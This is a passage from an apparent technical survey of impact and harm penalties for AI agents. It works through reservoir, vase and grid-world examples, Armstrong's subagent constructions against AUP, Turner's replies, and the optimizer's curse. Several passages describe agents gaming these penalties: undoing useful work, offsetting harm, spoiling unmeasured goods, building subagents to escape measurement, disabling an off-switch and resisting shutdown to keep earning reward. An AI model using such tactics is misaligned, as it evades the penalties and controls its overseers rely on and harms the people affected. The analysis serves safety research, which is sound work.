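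A measure of harm can do without a default by comparing the agent's options with each other. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and counts as harmed anyone who would have done better under the one that is worse on average. But *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out that such comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three equally common types of patient get results of 3, 2 and 1 from treatment A, 2, 1 and 3 from treatment B, and 1, 3 and 2 from treatment C. Choosing A over B leaves one type worse off, while choosing B over A leaves two types worse off, so A looks less harmful than B. By the same count, B looks less harmful than C, and C less harmful than A. An agent that controlled the order of the comparisons could arrive at any of the three. The comparisons also start from the current state at each step, so after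 the agent has disabled the spillway, its fast release still compares well with doing nothing.

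## Offsetting one effect against another

The spillway trick lowers measured harm by changing the baseline. An agent can also lower measured harm without changing the baseline, by adding a second effect that cancels the first in the calculation. This is called *offsetting*. The agent can either undo its own earlier effect or make up for a harm to some people with a benefit to others.

### Saving the vase and putting it back

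Krakovna and colleagues illustrate undoing with a vase on a conveyor belt. If nobody intervenes, the vase falls off the end and breaks. The designers reward the agent for taking the vase off the belt, so it does this and collects the reward. From then on, the real vase is intact but the vase in the initial-inaction baseline is broken, and the agent receives a penalty at every step for the difference. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which lets the vase break as it did in the baseline. The agent still keeps its reward. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per step, the agent's penalties total 5 if it keeps the vase safe for fifty steps, but only 0.2 if it puts the vase back after two.

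This happens only if the measure penalizes the rescue. A measure of counterfactual harm to the vase's owner would not, since the rescue leaves the owner better off. But a useful act often leaves someone else worse off, and then a harm penalty creates the same incentive. Suppose a storm would lower the village's welfare from 100 to 60, and the designers give the reservoir agent a reward of 40 for closing a flood barrier in time. Farmers downstream rely on the floodwater and lose 10 without it. With λ = 2 and a single comparison with inaction at the end, the agent scores 40 − 20 = 20 if it leaves the barrier closed. If it earns the reward and then reopens the barrier, the village floods, and both the village and the farmers end up where inaction would have left them. The measured harm is then zero, so the agent scores 40.

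### Closing the door

Sometimes designers want the agent to undo what it did. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Suppose the agent loses 5 points if the vase breaks and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. In the initial-inaction baseline, where the agent never acts, the door stays shut and the vase stays intact, so a broken vase is penalized as a difference from the baseline. The agent therefore closes the door to avoid the larger loss.

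With a stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is in the same position as the car at the red light. It loses 5 points when it opens the door. Closing the door would lose it 1 more without restoring the 5, so the agent walks away and the vase breaks.

The stepwise baseline stops the agent from putting the other vase back on the belt for the same reason, which is that undoing an effect doesn't reduce the penalty the agent has already received for it. The penalty calculation doesn't distinguish effects that were the purpose of the task, such as taking the vase off the belt, from effects that were only a means to it, such as opening the door. The baseline therefore prevents both good and bad undoing.

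Naiff and Goel regard undoing an effect soon afterwards as mostly harmless and often useful, but warn against undoing changes made long ago, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. If the reservoir agent opened an irrigation channel five years ago and farmers have since planted orchards along it, closing the channel would ruin them. The initial-inaction baseline has no channel or orchards, so the measured harm of closing the channel could be zero. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent choose a whole policy for a limited period and compare it with inaction over that period. The agent could then undo recent effects but would have no incentive to undo older ones. But it would escape the penalty for any effect that appeared after the period ended.

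### Rewarding the finished state

Krakovna and colleagues propose to keep the initial-inaction baseline, allow all undoing, and use the task reward to protect the effects the designers want. The designers would reward the agent at every step at which the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. If the agent put the vase back, it would stop receiving this reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable demand on designers, because a reward function is supposed to describe what the task should achieve.

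Lindner and colleagues doubt that designers can do even this, since all but the simplest tasks have too many consequences to reward individually. They also raise other objections. First, the finished state may itself have harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them. In the flood-barrier example, the reward for a closed barrier has to exceed the penalty of 20 for the farmers' loss. If the designers set it at 100 to be safe, the agent will keep the barrier closed even when the water behind it starts to flood another village. Second, many tasks have no finished state. An agent that sells water all year earns its reward in small amounts, and there is no single state in which its job is done.

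The third objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Let r be the reward per step for an intact vase and p the weighted penalty per step for differing from the baseline. The agent gets r − p per step if it keeps the vase intact and 0 if it lets the vase break, so it keeps the vase intact only if r is greater than p. But then it gains from every further step of operation until it is shut down. With r = 1, p = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.99, it would lose 0.4/0.01 = 40 by being shut down. In this simple case, any reward that prevents undoing also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. The designers could give the agent a reward of 40 at shutdown if the vase is still intact, but they would have to get the amount right, because an agent that expected more than it could earn by running would try to get itself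 shut down.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. For a task with a clear goal, the consequences of the task are the events caused by reaching that goal. The baseline would discourage the agent from interfering with those events and let it undo everything else. This separates the vase on the belt from the open door. But the consequences of a task can also be harmful. Closing the barrier causes both the village's safety and the farmers' loss, so the agent would have no incentive to bring the farmers water by another route. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal.

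### Disagreement about good repairs

Researchers now also treat undoing as a skill that agents should have. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that operate a computer and have already caused damage, for example by installing a malicious update. The agent must get from the harmful state to a safe one, and should do so by the route people would prefer. Li and colleagues asked people with programming skills to explain their choices between recovery plans, and drew up eight criteria from the answers. One is "side harms", which measures how well a plan avoids creating new harms. Others include speed, thoroughness and respect for the user's choices.

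Across 1,130 comparisons, people tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. But two people rating the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues conclude that good recovery involves value trade-offs with no single correct answer. Careless ratings could also have lowered the figure. Either way, a designer who wanted to reward desirable undoing would have only a noisy standard to work from.

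Such a reward would also need limits, because an agent that earned extra reward for good repairs could increase its reward by causing damage it was good at repairing. Li and colleagues avoid this by using their preference model only to choose among plans after the harm has happened. They don't train the agent on the model's scores. They also assume that a separate classifier correctly labels each state as harmful or safe.

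### Netting harm against benefit

The second form of offsetting, *netting*, leaves the harm in place and adds a benefit for someone else. Suppose a second village lies on a canal that the same reservoir feeds. A fast release lowers the first village's welfare from 100 to 70 and raises the second's from 100 to 130. Treating each village as one person, the designers can add up the utilities before or after they take the maximum with zero:

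utilities added first: max(0, (100 + 100) − (70 + 130)) = 0

losses added person by person: max(0, 100 − 70) + max(0, 100 − 130) = 30

At λ = 2, the fast release scores 50 under the first rule and −10 under the second, compared with 20 for a slow release that harms no one.

The agent can look for a benefit that takes little reward to add, rather than rely on a canal that happens to provide one. As with tampering, it can give up almost 30 units of reward to bring the measured harm down to zero and still come out ahead, but here the second village does gain. Someone who cares only about total welfare would see nothing wrong with the result. But the people in the flooded village still lose 30, and the penalty no longer gives the agent any reason to avoid that loss.

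The objective of Richens and colleagues makes it harder for an agent to offset one person's loss with another's gain, but does not rule it out. They define harm for a single user, but the definition can be extended to several people by adding up the harm to each. If the agent's reward is everyone's total utility, a gain of 30 for the second village still counts in the agent's favour, but the first village's loss counts 1 + λ times. With λ = 1, the canal would have to bring the second village at least 60 to justify the flood.

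Designers can also stop counting gains. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) add other people's expected future returns to the agent's reward, and in one version they cap each return at its value in the starting state. The second village then counts as 100 instead of 130, so its gain no longer offsets the first village's loss. Alamdari and colleagues concede that the agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to counterbalance it. This can happen when one value function covers several things. For example, if a single function describes a household, the agent can flood the cellar and offset the loss by improving the harvest.

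The paper also considers separate weights for different people and a rule that counts only the person who is worst off. The second rule lets the agent harm everyone else as long as no one falls below the current minimum. If a hamlet upstream has a welfare of 60, the agent can lower the village's welfare from 100 to 70 without changing the minimum.

### Averaging over contexts and people

*Quantifying Harm* starts with one person in a fully known situation. If an act causes an outcome relative to some alternative, its harm is

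harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility under the alternative) − actual utility)

for the alternative that makes this number largest. The default is a ceiling on what the person can claim, and so is the best available alternative. Suppose a diner has a $100 bill and only $5 in her wallet, and she leaves the waiter $1. She harms him by the $4 he could have received, even though the customary tip is $20.

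When the situation is uncertain, the obvious step is to average the harm over the possible contexts. Which action counts as less harmful can then depend on the default. In one example, medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery either kills the patient (utility 0) with probability p or restores full health (utility 1). If the default is full health, surgery is less harmful whenever p is below 0.5. If the patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p.

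Averaging can also conflict with what people choose. In another example, a car driving at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves the risk. A fast, safe trip is worth 1, a slower one 0.9 and a fatal crash −1,000,000. The expected utility is about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed. Maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected harm therefore both favour the lower speed, but most people drive at the limit and want driverless cars to do the same.

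*Quantifying Harm* accounts for this with *probability weighting*, which replaces each probability with a weight that reflects how seriously people take it. If a chance of one in two million gets a weight of zero, the faster car looks better. This may describe drivers accurately, but it would be dangerous in a penalty. An agent could impose a one-in-two-million risk of death on five million people with no measured harm, although 2.5 of them would die on average. It could also avoid the penalty for a larger risk by dividing it, because the formula weights each context separately. If the agent's model splits a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster into 2,000 equally likely contexts, each has a chance of one in two million and gets a weight of zero.

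The same weighting helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Many people judge one premature death to be worse than five million moderate headaches. They also accept that five million people with headaches may each take a one-in-a-million risk of dying when they drive to buy medicine, so the headaches seem worse than the risk. But exposing five million people to the same risk from a poisonous gas seems worse than one death, which makes the three judgements circular. *Quantifying Harm* breaks the circle by treating the drive and the gas as different cases, since people tend to ignore familiar risks and exaggerate frightening new ones. This explains the judgements, but about five people die in either case, and it is hard to see why a safety measure should give less weight to the deaths on the road.

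Another problem with adding up harms across people is that enough headaches will outweigh a death, as long as each headache counts as some harm. The sum also leaves out who suffers. If a policy causes one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people out of 100,000, the total is the same whether those people all belong to one poor minority or were selected by chance, but most people would object more strongly in the first case.

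In response, *Quantifying Harm* sketches a fairness penalty. Designers list the groups that a policy must not single out. If the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than β, they add α to the policy's total harm. If α is large enough, a policy that singles out no listed group always ranks above one that does. If every policy singles out a listed group, they all receive the same penalty, and the ranking again depends only on the total harm before the penalty.

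A capable agent could exploit this rule by harming more people. Suppose ten people in a population of 100 form a listed group, and a policy harms each of them by 5. The general average is 0.5, so the group exceeds it by 4.5. With β = 4, the policy incurs α. If the agent also harms each of the other ninety people by 1, the general average rises to 1.4, the gap shrinks to 3.6 and α no longer applies. Total harm rises from 50 to 140, but the agent prefers the more harmful policy whenever α is greater than 90.

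A measure of harm can nonetheless improve on total welfare. In a standard example, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Maximizing expected utility favours the operation. *Quantifying Harm* takes everyone's current state of health as the default, so killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms no one. But this assumes the patients have no claim to be saved. If their default were survival, then by the paper's formula, leaving them to die would harm five people and the operation would harm only one.

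### The cost of forbidding all netting

Designers might instead add up each person's losses and give no credit for gains. This would block the canal trick, but it would also penalize almost any action that affects many people. Naiff and Goel note that even lifting a finger can change the weather and, through it, which children people conceive. Suppose a slow release leaves 5,000 people better off by 0.01 each and another 5,000 worse off by 0.01 each. The losses total 50, more than the 30 from the flood. At λ = 2, the slow release scores 20 − 100 = −80, so the agent does nothing.

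Designers can avoid part of this problem by averaging over luck before they take the maximum, as Kosoy's principle does. If nobody can predict who will gain and who will lose, each person's expected change is zero, and so is the measured harm. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the incentive to do nothing grows as agents get better at predicting detailed consequences. An agent with a good enough model could predict which 5,000 people would lose, so their expected losses would count as harm.

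Some small losses are easy to predict even without such a model. If a slow release lowers the price of water and a rival supplier loses 12 as a result, the release scores 20 − 24 = −4, however much the buyers gain. Not letting gains offset losses can even encourage the agent to undo useful work. In the flood-barrier example, if the designers added up the utilities first, the village's gain of 40 would outweigh the farmers' loss of 10, and the agent would have no reason to reopen the barrier.

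With a default utility, even inaction may count as harmful. For the disease that kills half of untreated patients, *Quantifying Harm* sets the default at being cured and compares each treatment with all the other options, assuming their effects are independent. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, because 20% die and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of those. Treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills. By the same reasoning, giving no treatment harms 46%. An agent penalized for harm could still rank the three options and choose treatment 1, but a rule against causing any harm would forbid all of them.

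The rule would be less restrictive if it ignored small losses. *Quantifying Harm* allows for a range of outcomes that count as neither harm nor benefit. For example, if guests at a child's birthday party usually bring presents worth $15 to $20, a present in that range neither harms nor benefits the child. Designers could set the lower limit of this range slightly below people's present welfare. But an agent could then take 0.01 from each of 10,000 people without penalty, for a total of 100, which is more than three times what the village loses in the flood.

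Most of these measures still let a gain to one person offset a loss to the same person, because they give each person a single utility. If the reservoir agent floods the houses and then pays every household enough to bring its welfare back to 100, the measured harm is zero, even when the designers add up losses person by person. Courts settle many damage claims this way, and the households have no complaint as long as the welfare number accounts for everything they lost.

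## Harm that the measure does not describe

Any welfare measure that designers can compute leaves something out. An agent can exploit this through *redescription*, which means bringing about harm in a form that the measure does not count as harm by that agent. The harm may affect something the measure has no variable for, or the agent may bring it about through another system.

### Flooded houses and spoiled wells

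Suppose the designers of the reservoir agent can't compute the village's welfare directly, so they count 1 unit of harm for each flooded house. A fast release floods thirty houses, so it still scores −10 at λ = 2. The agent then finds an old drainage cut through the cattle pastures. Sending the water that way reduces its reward by 5 and keeps every house dry, but it washes manure into the wells. Illness and the need to cart in drinking water lower the villagers' welfare by 30, as much as the flood would have. The measured harm is zero, so the agent scores 45, compared with 20 for a slow release.

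The designers can add the wells to the list, but the agent may then find a route that ruins the orchards or washes out the road to the hospital. Each addition helps only if it increases the smallest amount of reward the agent must give up to carry out an exploit. The list doesn't have to be complete, because the agent gains nothing from an exploit that loses it 30 units of reward or more. But the designers have to know what the agent could do while losing less than 30 units, and a more capable agent can do more.

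### Twenty billion questions

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, so many that a powerful AI could not avoid disturbing some of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". They note that every action physically changes everything, if only by moving particles around, so they focus on whether an AI has an *important* impact, and they don't expect anyone to list all the important impacts in advance. An earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, suggested using the volume of sewage in every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses, and conceded that the method was not fool-proof.

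These quantities are tripwires rather than a list of harms. An AI that seized the world's resources would probably disturb some of them. Because the AI would have to satisfy the constraints on all of them at once, Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes to become much harder to find as the number of quantities grows.

To define the baseline, the designers start the AI with a signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. If the signal fails, the AI stays off. Let V stand for one complete set of answers to all the questions, with continuous quantities rounded into bins. One version of the penalty is

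penalty = max over all V of | P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off) |

where P is the AI's own estimate of the probability. Nobody has to measure the billions of quantities, because they serve only to define what the AI estimates.

This formula becomes less sensitive as the description becomes more detailed. Suppose the description consists of forty independent yes-or-no questions, each with even odds if the AI is off. There are about a trillion possible sets of answers, each with a probability of about one in a trillion. If the AI makes one answer certain, for example that the wells go bad, half of the sets become impossible and the rest become twice as likely. No probability changes by more than a trillionth, so the penalty is practically zero. The penalty becomes large only if the AI makes one complete set of answers likely.

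Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other ways of combining the differences. Adding them up and halving the total gives a number between 0 and 1, and the spoiled wells then count for 0.5. But this version also gives large penalties for trivial changes. If a slow release shifts 10,000 such questions from even odds to 51%, the penalty is about 0.68, which is higher than for the wells. Designers therefore have to choose between a coarse description that misses harms and a fine one that makes every action look large.

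Armstrong and Levinstein respond that only changes that are predictable in advance should count. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. The effect is large, but nobody could have foreseen it, so the breakfast barely changes the probabilities. As with the harms to individuals in the previous section, excluding unpredictable changes works less well the better the AI can predict. Some effects are also easy to foresee, since even the news that the AI had done something might spread and influence economic policy or the development of AI. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that there may then be no safe weight for the penalty, because the AI either does nothing or has a large impact.

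A comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact* describes a worse outcome, in which an AI that could predict the butterfly effects of its own existence might intervene on a massive scale to cancel them and return the world to the path it would otherwise have taken. The comment adds that giving some questions more weight than others would not prevent this offsetting.

The tripwires also protect only against very large changes. Spoiling the wells in one village, for example, doesn't affect the air pressure in Dhaka. Armstrong and Levinstein want to stop an AI before it starts to transform the world, because an AI that already controlled the world could set the variables to any values.

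Another approach is to measure impact by how easy it is to detect, which requires no list of questions. An ideal observer fifty years later would examine randomly chosen facts about the world to work out whether the AI was ever on. The fewer facts the observer needs to reach odds of ten to one, the greater the AI's impact. But this measures how widely a change has spread, not how much it hurts anyone. A murder may affect very few of the world's facts, so it could count as a smaller impact than a new fashion in hats, which appears in millions of photographs.

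Since a strict penalty would also block useful effects, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt some effects on purpose. In one design, the AI sends a message, and the penalty compares only worlds in which the message is the same. The penalty then covers everything the AI does except what follows from the message. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message can still be very dangerous. For example, if the reservoir agent's exempt message is the weekly release schedule, the agent can schedule a fast release.

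### Harm through a second system

Most penalties apply to one particular agent, so several agents can each incur a small penalty while their joint effect is large. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately in one of their designs, in which a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI computes the laser's horizontal coordinate, and another computes the vertical one. The designers give each AI an objective that counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so sending the correct coordinate has almost no impact, and both AIs send it. Because both are in fact on, the laser hits the asteroid.

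Here the designers want the joint effect. But a series of low-impact AIs might also together have a large impact that nobody intended, which Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known problem. A single agent can cause this by building the other system itself. A *subagent* is a second system that an agent builds or enlists to pursue the agent's goal. Using a subagent is like acting through people, except that the agent can program the subagent exactly as it likes.

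In 2020, Armstrong argued that subagents can defeat penalties on an agent's abilities, such as attainable utility preservation (AUP). His fullest account is *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The agent is a robot on a grid. Its task is to get a robot onto a blue button, and it doesn't matter which robot. There is also a red button, which stands for a power that the designers don't want the agent to gain. A single auxiliary reward pays 1 the first time any robot steps on the red button. The penalty depends on how well the agent could pursue this auxiliary reward if it tried. If the agent is d moves from the red button, its ability is

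V(s) = γᵈ

where γ is the discount factor. The agent starts eight moves away, so under the initial-inaction baseline its ability stays at γ⁸. Consider first a penalty on gains only:

penalty = max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸)

With γ = 0.9, for example, the baseline is 0.43. An agent one move from the red button has an ability of 0.9 and gets a penalty of 0.47 before weighting. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so an agent with a heavy penalty takes a long, winding corridor instead.

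However, the agent can also build a subagent from parts lying nearby and send it down the short route until it is one move from the red button. V(s) measures what the *agent* could achieve by changing its own behaviour. The agent is still eight moves from the button, and the subagent's program doesn't let it take orders, so the agent's ability stays at 0.43 and the penalty stays at zero. If the subagent would obey when the agent shouted "go south!", that option would count as part of the agent's ability, so the agent has to give up control of the subagent to benefit.

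The agent must also avoid a penalty for building the subagent, so it assembles the subagent without legs, gives it a program that is hard to change, and attaches the legs last. Under this program, the subagent stays idle until it detects that the agent is not pursuing the auxiliary reward. V(s) is calculated as if the agent pursued this reward, so the subagent stays idle in the calculation and V(s) does not change. The agent never actually pursues the auxiliary reward, so the subagent soon starts to act.

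A companion post, *Appendix*, shows how a subagent can become powerful even if the penalty also covers losses of ability. In this version, the only way to reach the red button is to teleport, and any robot that steps into one of several alcoves can teleport from then on. An agent without a subagent keeps a constant distance from the alcoves and zigzags slowly towards its goal. With a subagent, it stays where it is while the subagent enters an alcove and teleports to the blue button. The subagent also commits to taking the agent to the red button in two turns if the agent ever asks. The agent never asks, but because it could, its measured ability stays up while the subagent can go anywhere.

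### Where the subagent fails

The trick has limits. If the red button lies directly on the subagent's path, then as the subagent approaches the button, the agent could earn the auxiliary reward by waiting. This raises the agent's measured ability, and the agent incurs a penalty. The subagent is therefore free to gain the power to press the button but not to press it. In the reservoir example, if one auxiliary reward depends on the main gate being open, a subagent can't open the gate without raising the penalty. But it can take control of the gate and use that control in ways that no auxiliary reward covers.

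A penalty on lost ability is harder to escape. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, and its ability drops from 0.43 to 0. To avoid a penalty for the loss, it needs a subagent that obeys orders. Armstrong also gives a general argument. Together, the agent and the subagent can do at least as much as the agent could by itself, so

ability lost by the pair ≤ ability lost by the agent

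A limit on the agent's measured loss therefore limits the pair's loss too. But the pair may have gained far more than the agent alone, so a small measured gain does not rule out a large gain for the pair.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* sums up the results for three measures under the initial-inaction baseline.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does the subagent neutralize the penalty? |
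|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility (AUP) | Probably | Mostly |

Using a subagent does not get around the twenty billion questions penalty, because its variables describe the world, not what the agent could do. A change in the Shanghai stock exchange counts equally whether the agent or a subagent caused it. Relative reachability also resists the trick because it penalizes only lost ability, while AUP also penalizes gains, which is mainly the part the subagent gets around. The entries for AUP are less certain because Armstrong demonstrates the trick in small grids with a single auxiliary reward, and each further reward adds a constraint on the subagent. He argues that a highly capable agent could satisfy many constraints at once, and that it only has to reduce the penalty.

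The stepwise-inaction baseline gives worse results. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong notes that once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever. Its behaviour then matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero under every measure, including twenty billion questions. A commenter replies that inaction rollouts would include what the subagent does after the agent stops acting, so building it would incur a penalty. Armstrong agrees that rollouts in effect restore an inaction baseline from that moment, but this restores limits only on what the subagent does, not on how powerful it becomes.

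The comment also suggests choosing auxiliary rewards so that any subagent is bound to earn at least one of them. Armstrong answers that the penalty for building a subagent would have to exceed the penalty for doing useful work without one, and that a subagent with fine control over the auxiliary rewards might keep its own penalty very low.

Counting a subagent's abilities as the agent's own would help, but designers would first need to define a subagent. Armstrong compares one to a boulder that the agent has set rolling. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning towards the red button, and a program keeps the subagent from doing so. It is unclear why a measure should include what the subagent could have done but not what the boulder could have done. The agent may not even need a subagent. If it disables its own ability to turn while walking, it can take the short route itself, because it can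 no longer turn off to the red button. In general, an agent can lower a penalty on what it could do by giving up options it never meant to use.

### Measuring ability at the agent's own task

Alex Turner, who led the work on AUP, replied in 2020 that the auxiliary reward was the weak point. A subagent can hold the agent's ability at some arbitrary goal constant while the agent becomes much better at its real task. Turner therefore proposed using the agent's own task reward, R, as the auxiliary reward. Leaving out the scaling term, the penalty becomes

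penalty = | Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅) |

where Q_R(s, a) is the most task reward the agent could expect after action a, and ∅ is doing nothing. Now let V_R(s) be the most task reward the agent could collect from state s, and let V_AUP(s) be the most it could collect after subtracting the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s) for every state s

The agent can't get much better at its penalized objective while its ability at the task stays low. A subagent that kept V_R low would also limit what the agent could gain, so Turner asked why the agent would build one.

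Turner then refined the formula to ignore the immediate reward from an action, penalize only increases in ability, and scale the penalty differently. In a small grid world with an off-switch, an agent with the original AUP penalty disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With the revised penalty, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. This result is encouraging, but the grid has no materials for building a subagent.

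Armstrong's answer, based on an idea from another reader, uses timing. Suppose the agent can finish a subagent on turn 10. It programs the subagent to restrain the agent for one turn if the subagent is finished on turn 10, and to start work on turn 11. If the agent pauses once and finishes on turn 11, the subagent starts work immediately. The expected task reward is the same whether the agent keeps building or pauses, so building incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty either.

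Turner's inequality still holds here, but V_R(s) is high. The penalty limits only the difference between acting and pausing for one turn, and the agent has arranged for both to lead to the same powerful subagent. Turner largely accepted the objection, although he expected better design choices to solve the problem. He gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

Using the agent's own reward also gives up much of the protection against ordinary side effects. If spoiling the wells doesn't make the reservoir agent better at earning its reward, the revised penalty doesn't discourage it. The original auxiliary rewards might at least have included one that depended on clean water.

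### Using people's own utility

A measure based on the utility of the people affected could cover the wells without naming them, as long as somebody's utility depends on clean water. Armstrong and Levinstein propose a version of this. They take a large set of utility functions and a large set of facts about the world, and define

penalty = max over u and S of | E(u given S and the AI is on) − E(u given S and the AI is off) |

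where u is one of the utility functions and S is some selection of the facts. If the set includes the villagers' utility functions, spoiling the wells incurs a penalty. Building a subagent to do it doesn't help, because the baseline is a world in which the AI is off and never builds one.

This moves the problem of description to the choice of utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI, or another very capable system, select a class that probably contains people's real utility functions, and adding others as a precaution. But a partly aligned agent making the selection can leave out the functions it intends to violate. If the designers make the set very broad instead, it will contain a function for which almost any action is a disaster, and since the formula takes the maximum, the agent will do nothing. To choose a narrower set, someone has to know what people care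 about.

Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argues that no measure can avoid this. A robot can take a shorter route if it kicks a bucket of water into a pool. If people just need a liquid in the bucket, they can refill it and nothing is lost. If the bucket holds a dead husband's bath water, the loss is permanent. The physical event is the same, and only people's preferences distinguish the two cases. Turner objected that AUP aims to stop an agent from taking power away from people, not to make such distinctions, and that an AUP agent would probably walk around the bucket anyway. Armstrong replied that an agent sometimes has to kick the bucket, and that an agent can't do anything if it refuses every act that some utility function counts as irreparable. Turner's answer is reasonable if the only concern is an AI seizing power, but a harm penalty also has to cover losses like that of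 the bath water.

Designers may not have to write down all of these preferences. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* notes that impact measures can penalize effects people want. A robot asked for coffee might buy it instead of making it, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker. The article proposes that an AI infer some preferences from the state of the world, which people have already arranged to suit themselves. If the villagers have covered their wells and fenced off the cattle, they probably care about clean water. But an agent can't learn this way about things that nobody has yet had to protect, such as wells that may have no fence because no cow has ever come near them.

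A measure based on utility must also specify whether to use people's preferences from before or after the agent acts. If the agent persuades the villagers that bottled water is better, they may no longer mind losing the wells, and the measured harm is zero under their new preferences. Using their preferences from before the agent started avoids this problem, but it also ignores changes of mind that the agent didn't influence.

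Finally, people's preferences depend on facts they may not know. If the well water is contaminated but tastes normal, the villagers will report that nothing is wrong until they fall ill. To count the harm before then, the measure has to apply their preferences to what is actually in the wells, so it relies on the agent's forecast of where the manure goes.

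## Errors in the agent's own world model

Suppose the harm measure now covers the wells, but the agent's map wrongly shows the old drainage cut ending in the river. The agent predicts that sending water through the cut will harm nobody, so the plan scores 45 and the agent carries it out. The wells go bad as before, although the designers left nothing out of the measure and the agent tricked nobody. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes a pizza drone that has a friendly goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery destination.

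An agent chooses a plan before acting, so it has to compute the plan's counterfactual harm in its world model. After a fast release, it can check its forecast for the village but not its forecast of the baseline. It can keep the gates shut on other days to learn what inaction leads to on average, but this doesn't correct a wrong baseline for a particular day. If the model wrongly predicts a flood for today, it puts the baseline at 70 and the measured harm of a fast release at zero. The release then floods the village, which ends up at 70 as predicted, and nobody finds out that the day would have been dry without the release.

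### How a search selects errors

A model can be right on average and still weaken the penalty. Suppose an agent compares plans that all earn the same reward and cause a harm of 10. The errors in its estimates of harm are independent, average zero, and have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The agent picks the plan with the lowest estimated harm.

| Plans compared | Average of the lowest estimate | True harm of the chosen plan |
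|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 10 |

With 1,000 plans, about one search in three turns up a plan with an estimate of zero or less. The agent has no intent to deceive anyone. It looks for low estimates, and a low estimate is more likely to be one that errs on the low side. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. For n plans, the lowest estimate averages

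true harm − σ × c(n)

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the errors and c(n) is the average distance, in standard deviations, of the lowest of n independent draws from the mean. It is 1.5 for ten plans, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million.

The same effect can change the reservoir agent's decision. Suppose the agent can time a fast release in many ways, each of which earns 50 and causes a true harm of 30, and its harm estimates have a standard deviation of 6. At λ = 2, the agent prefers a fast release to a slow one if it estimates the harm at below 15. The chance of at least one estimate this low is 0.6% for a single plan, 46% for a hundred plans and 99.8% for a thousand. Raising λ to 10 lowers the threshold to 3 and reduces the chance for a thousand plans to 0.3%, but the chance for a million plans is still 97%.

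These examples assume that all the harmful plans are equally harmful, so the search cannot find a milder one. If true harm also varies between plans, a wider search finds milder plans as well as larger errors. Suppose true harm averages 30, and both the true harms and the errors have a standard deviation of 6. The lowest of 1,000 estimates then averages 2.5, while the true harm of that plan averages 16. The search nearly halves the harm but appears to remove almost all of it. An agent that knew both spreads could correct for this by moving each estimate halfway back to 30. In the first example, the same kind of correction would return every estimate to 10. But the agent needs to know how large its errors are to make this correction, and it has no record of its errors on plans that nobody has tried.

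Correlated errors reduce the selection effect. If each pair of errors in the first example has a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the error variance is specific to each plan, and the lowest of 1,000 estimates averages 5.1 instead of 0.3. But the shared part of the error remains and may lower all the estimates. Errors can also be correlated within one kind of plan. A map that lacks the link between the drainage cut and the wells makes every plan that uses the cut look harmless, and the agent doesn't need a wide search to find one.

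A more capable agent probably searches more widely, but it should also predict better. Halving the standard deviation to 1.5 while raising the number of plans from a thousand to a million brings the lowest estimate up from 0.3 to 2.7. Under these assumptions, accuracy matters more than the width of the search. As support for the link between capability and prediction, Levine describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that any agent able to achieve a large enough family of multi-step goals must have an accurate predictive model of its environment. For goals that chain n sub-goals, the error in each probability that an observer can extract from the agent's behaviour shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

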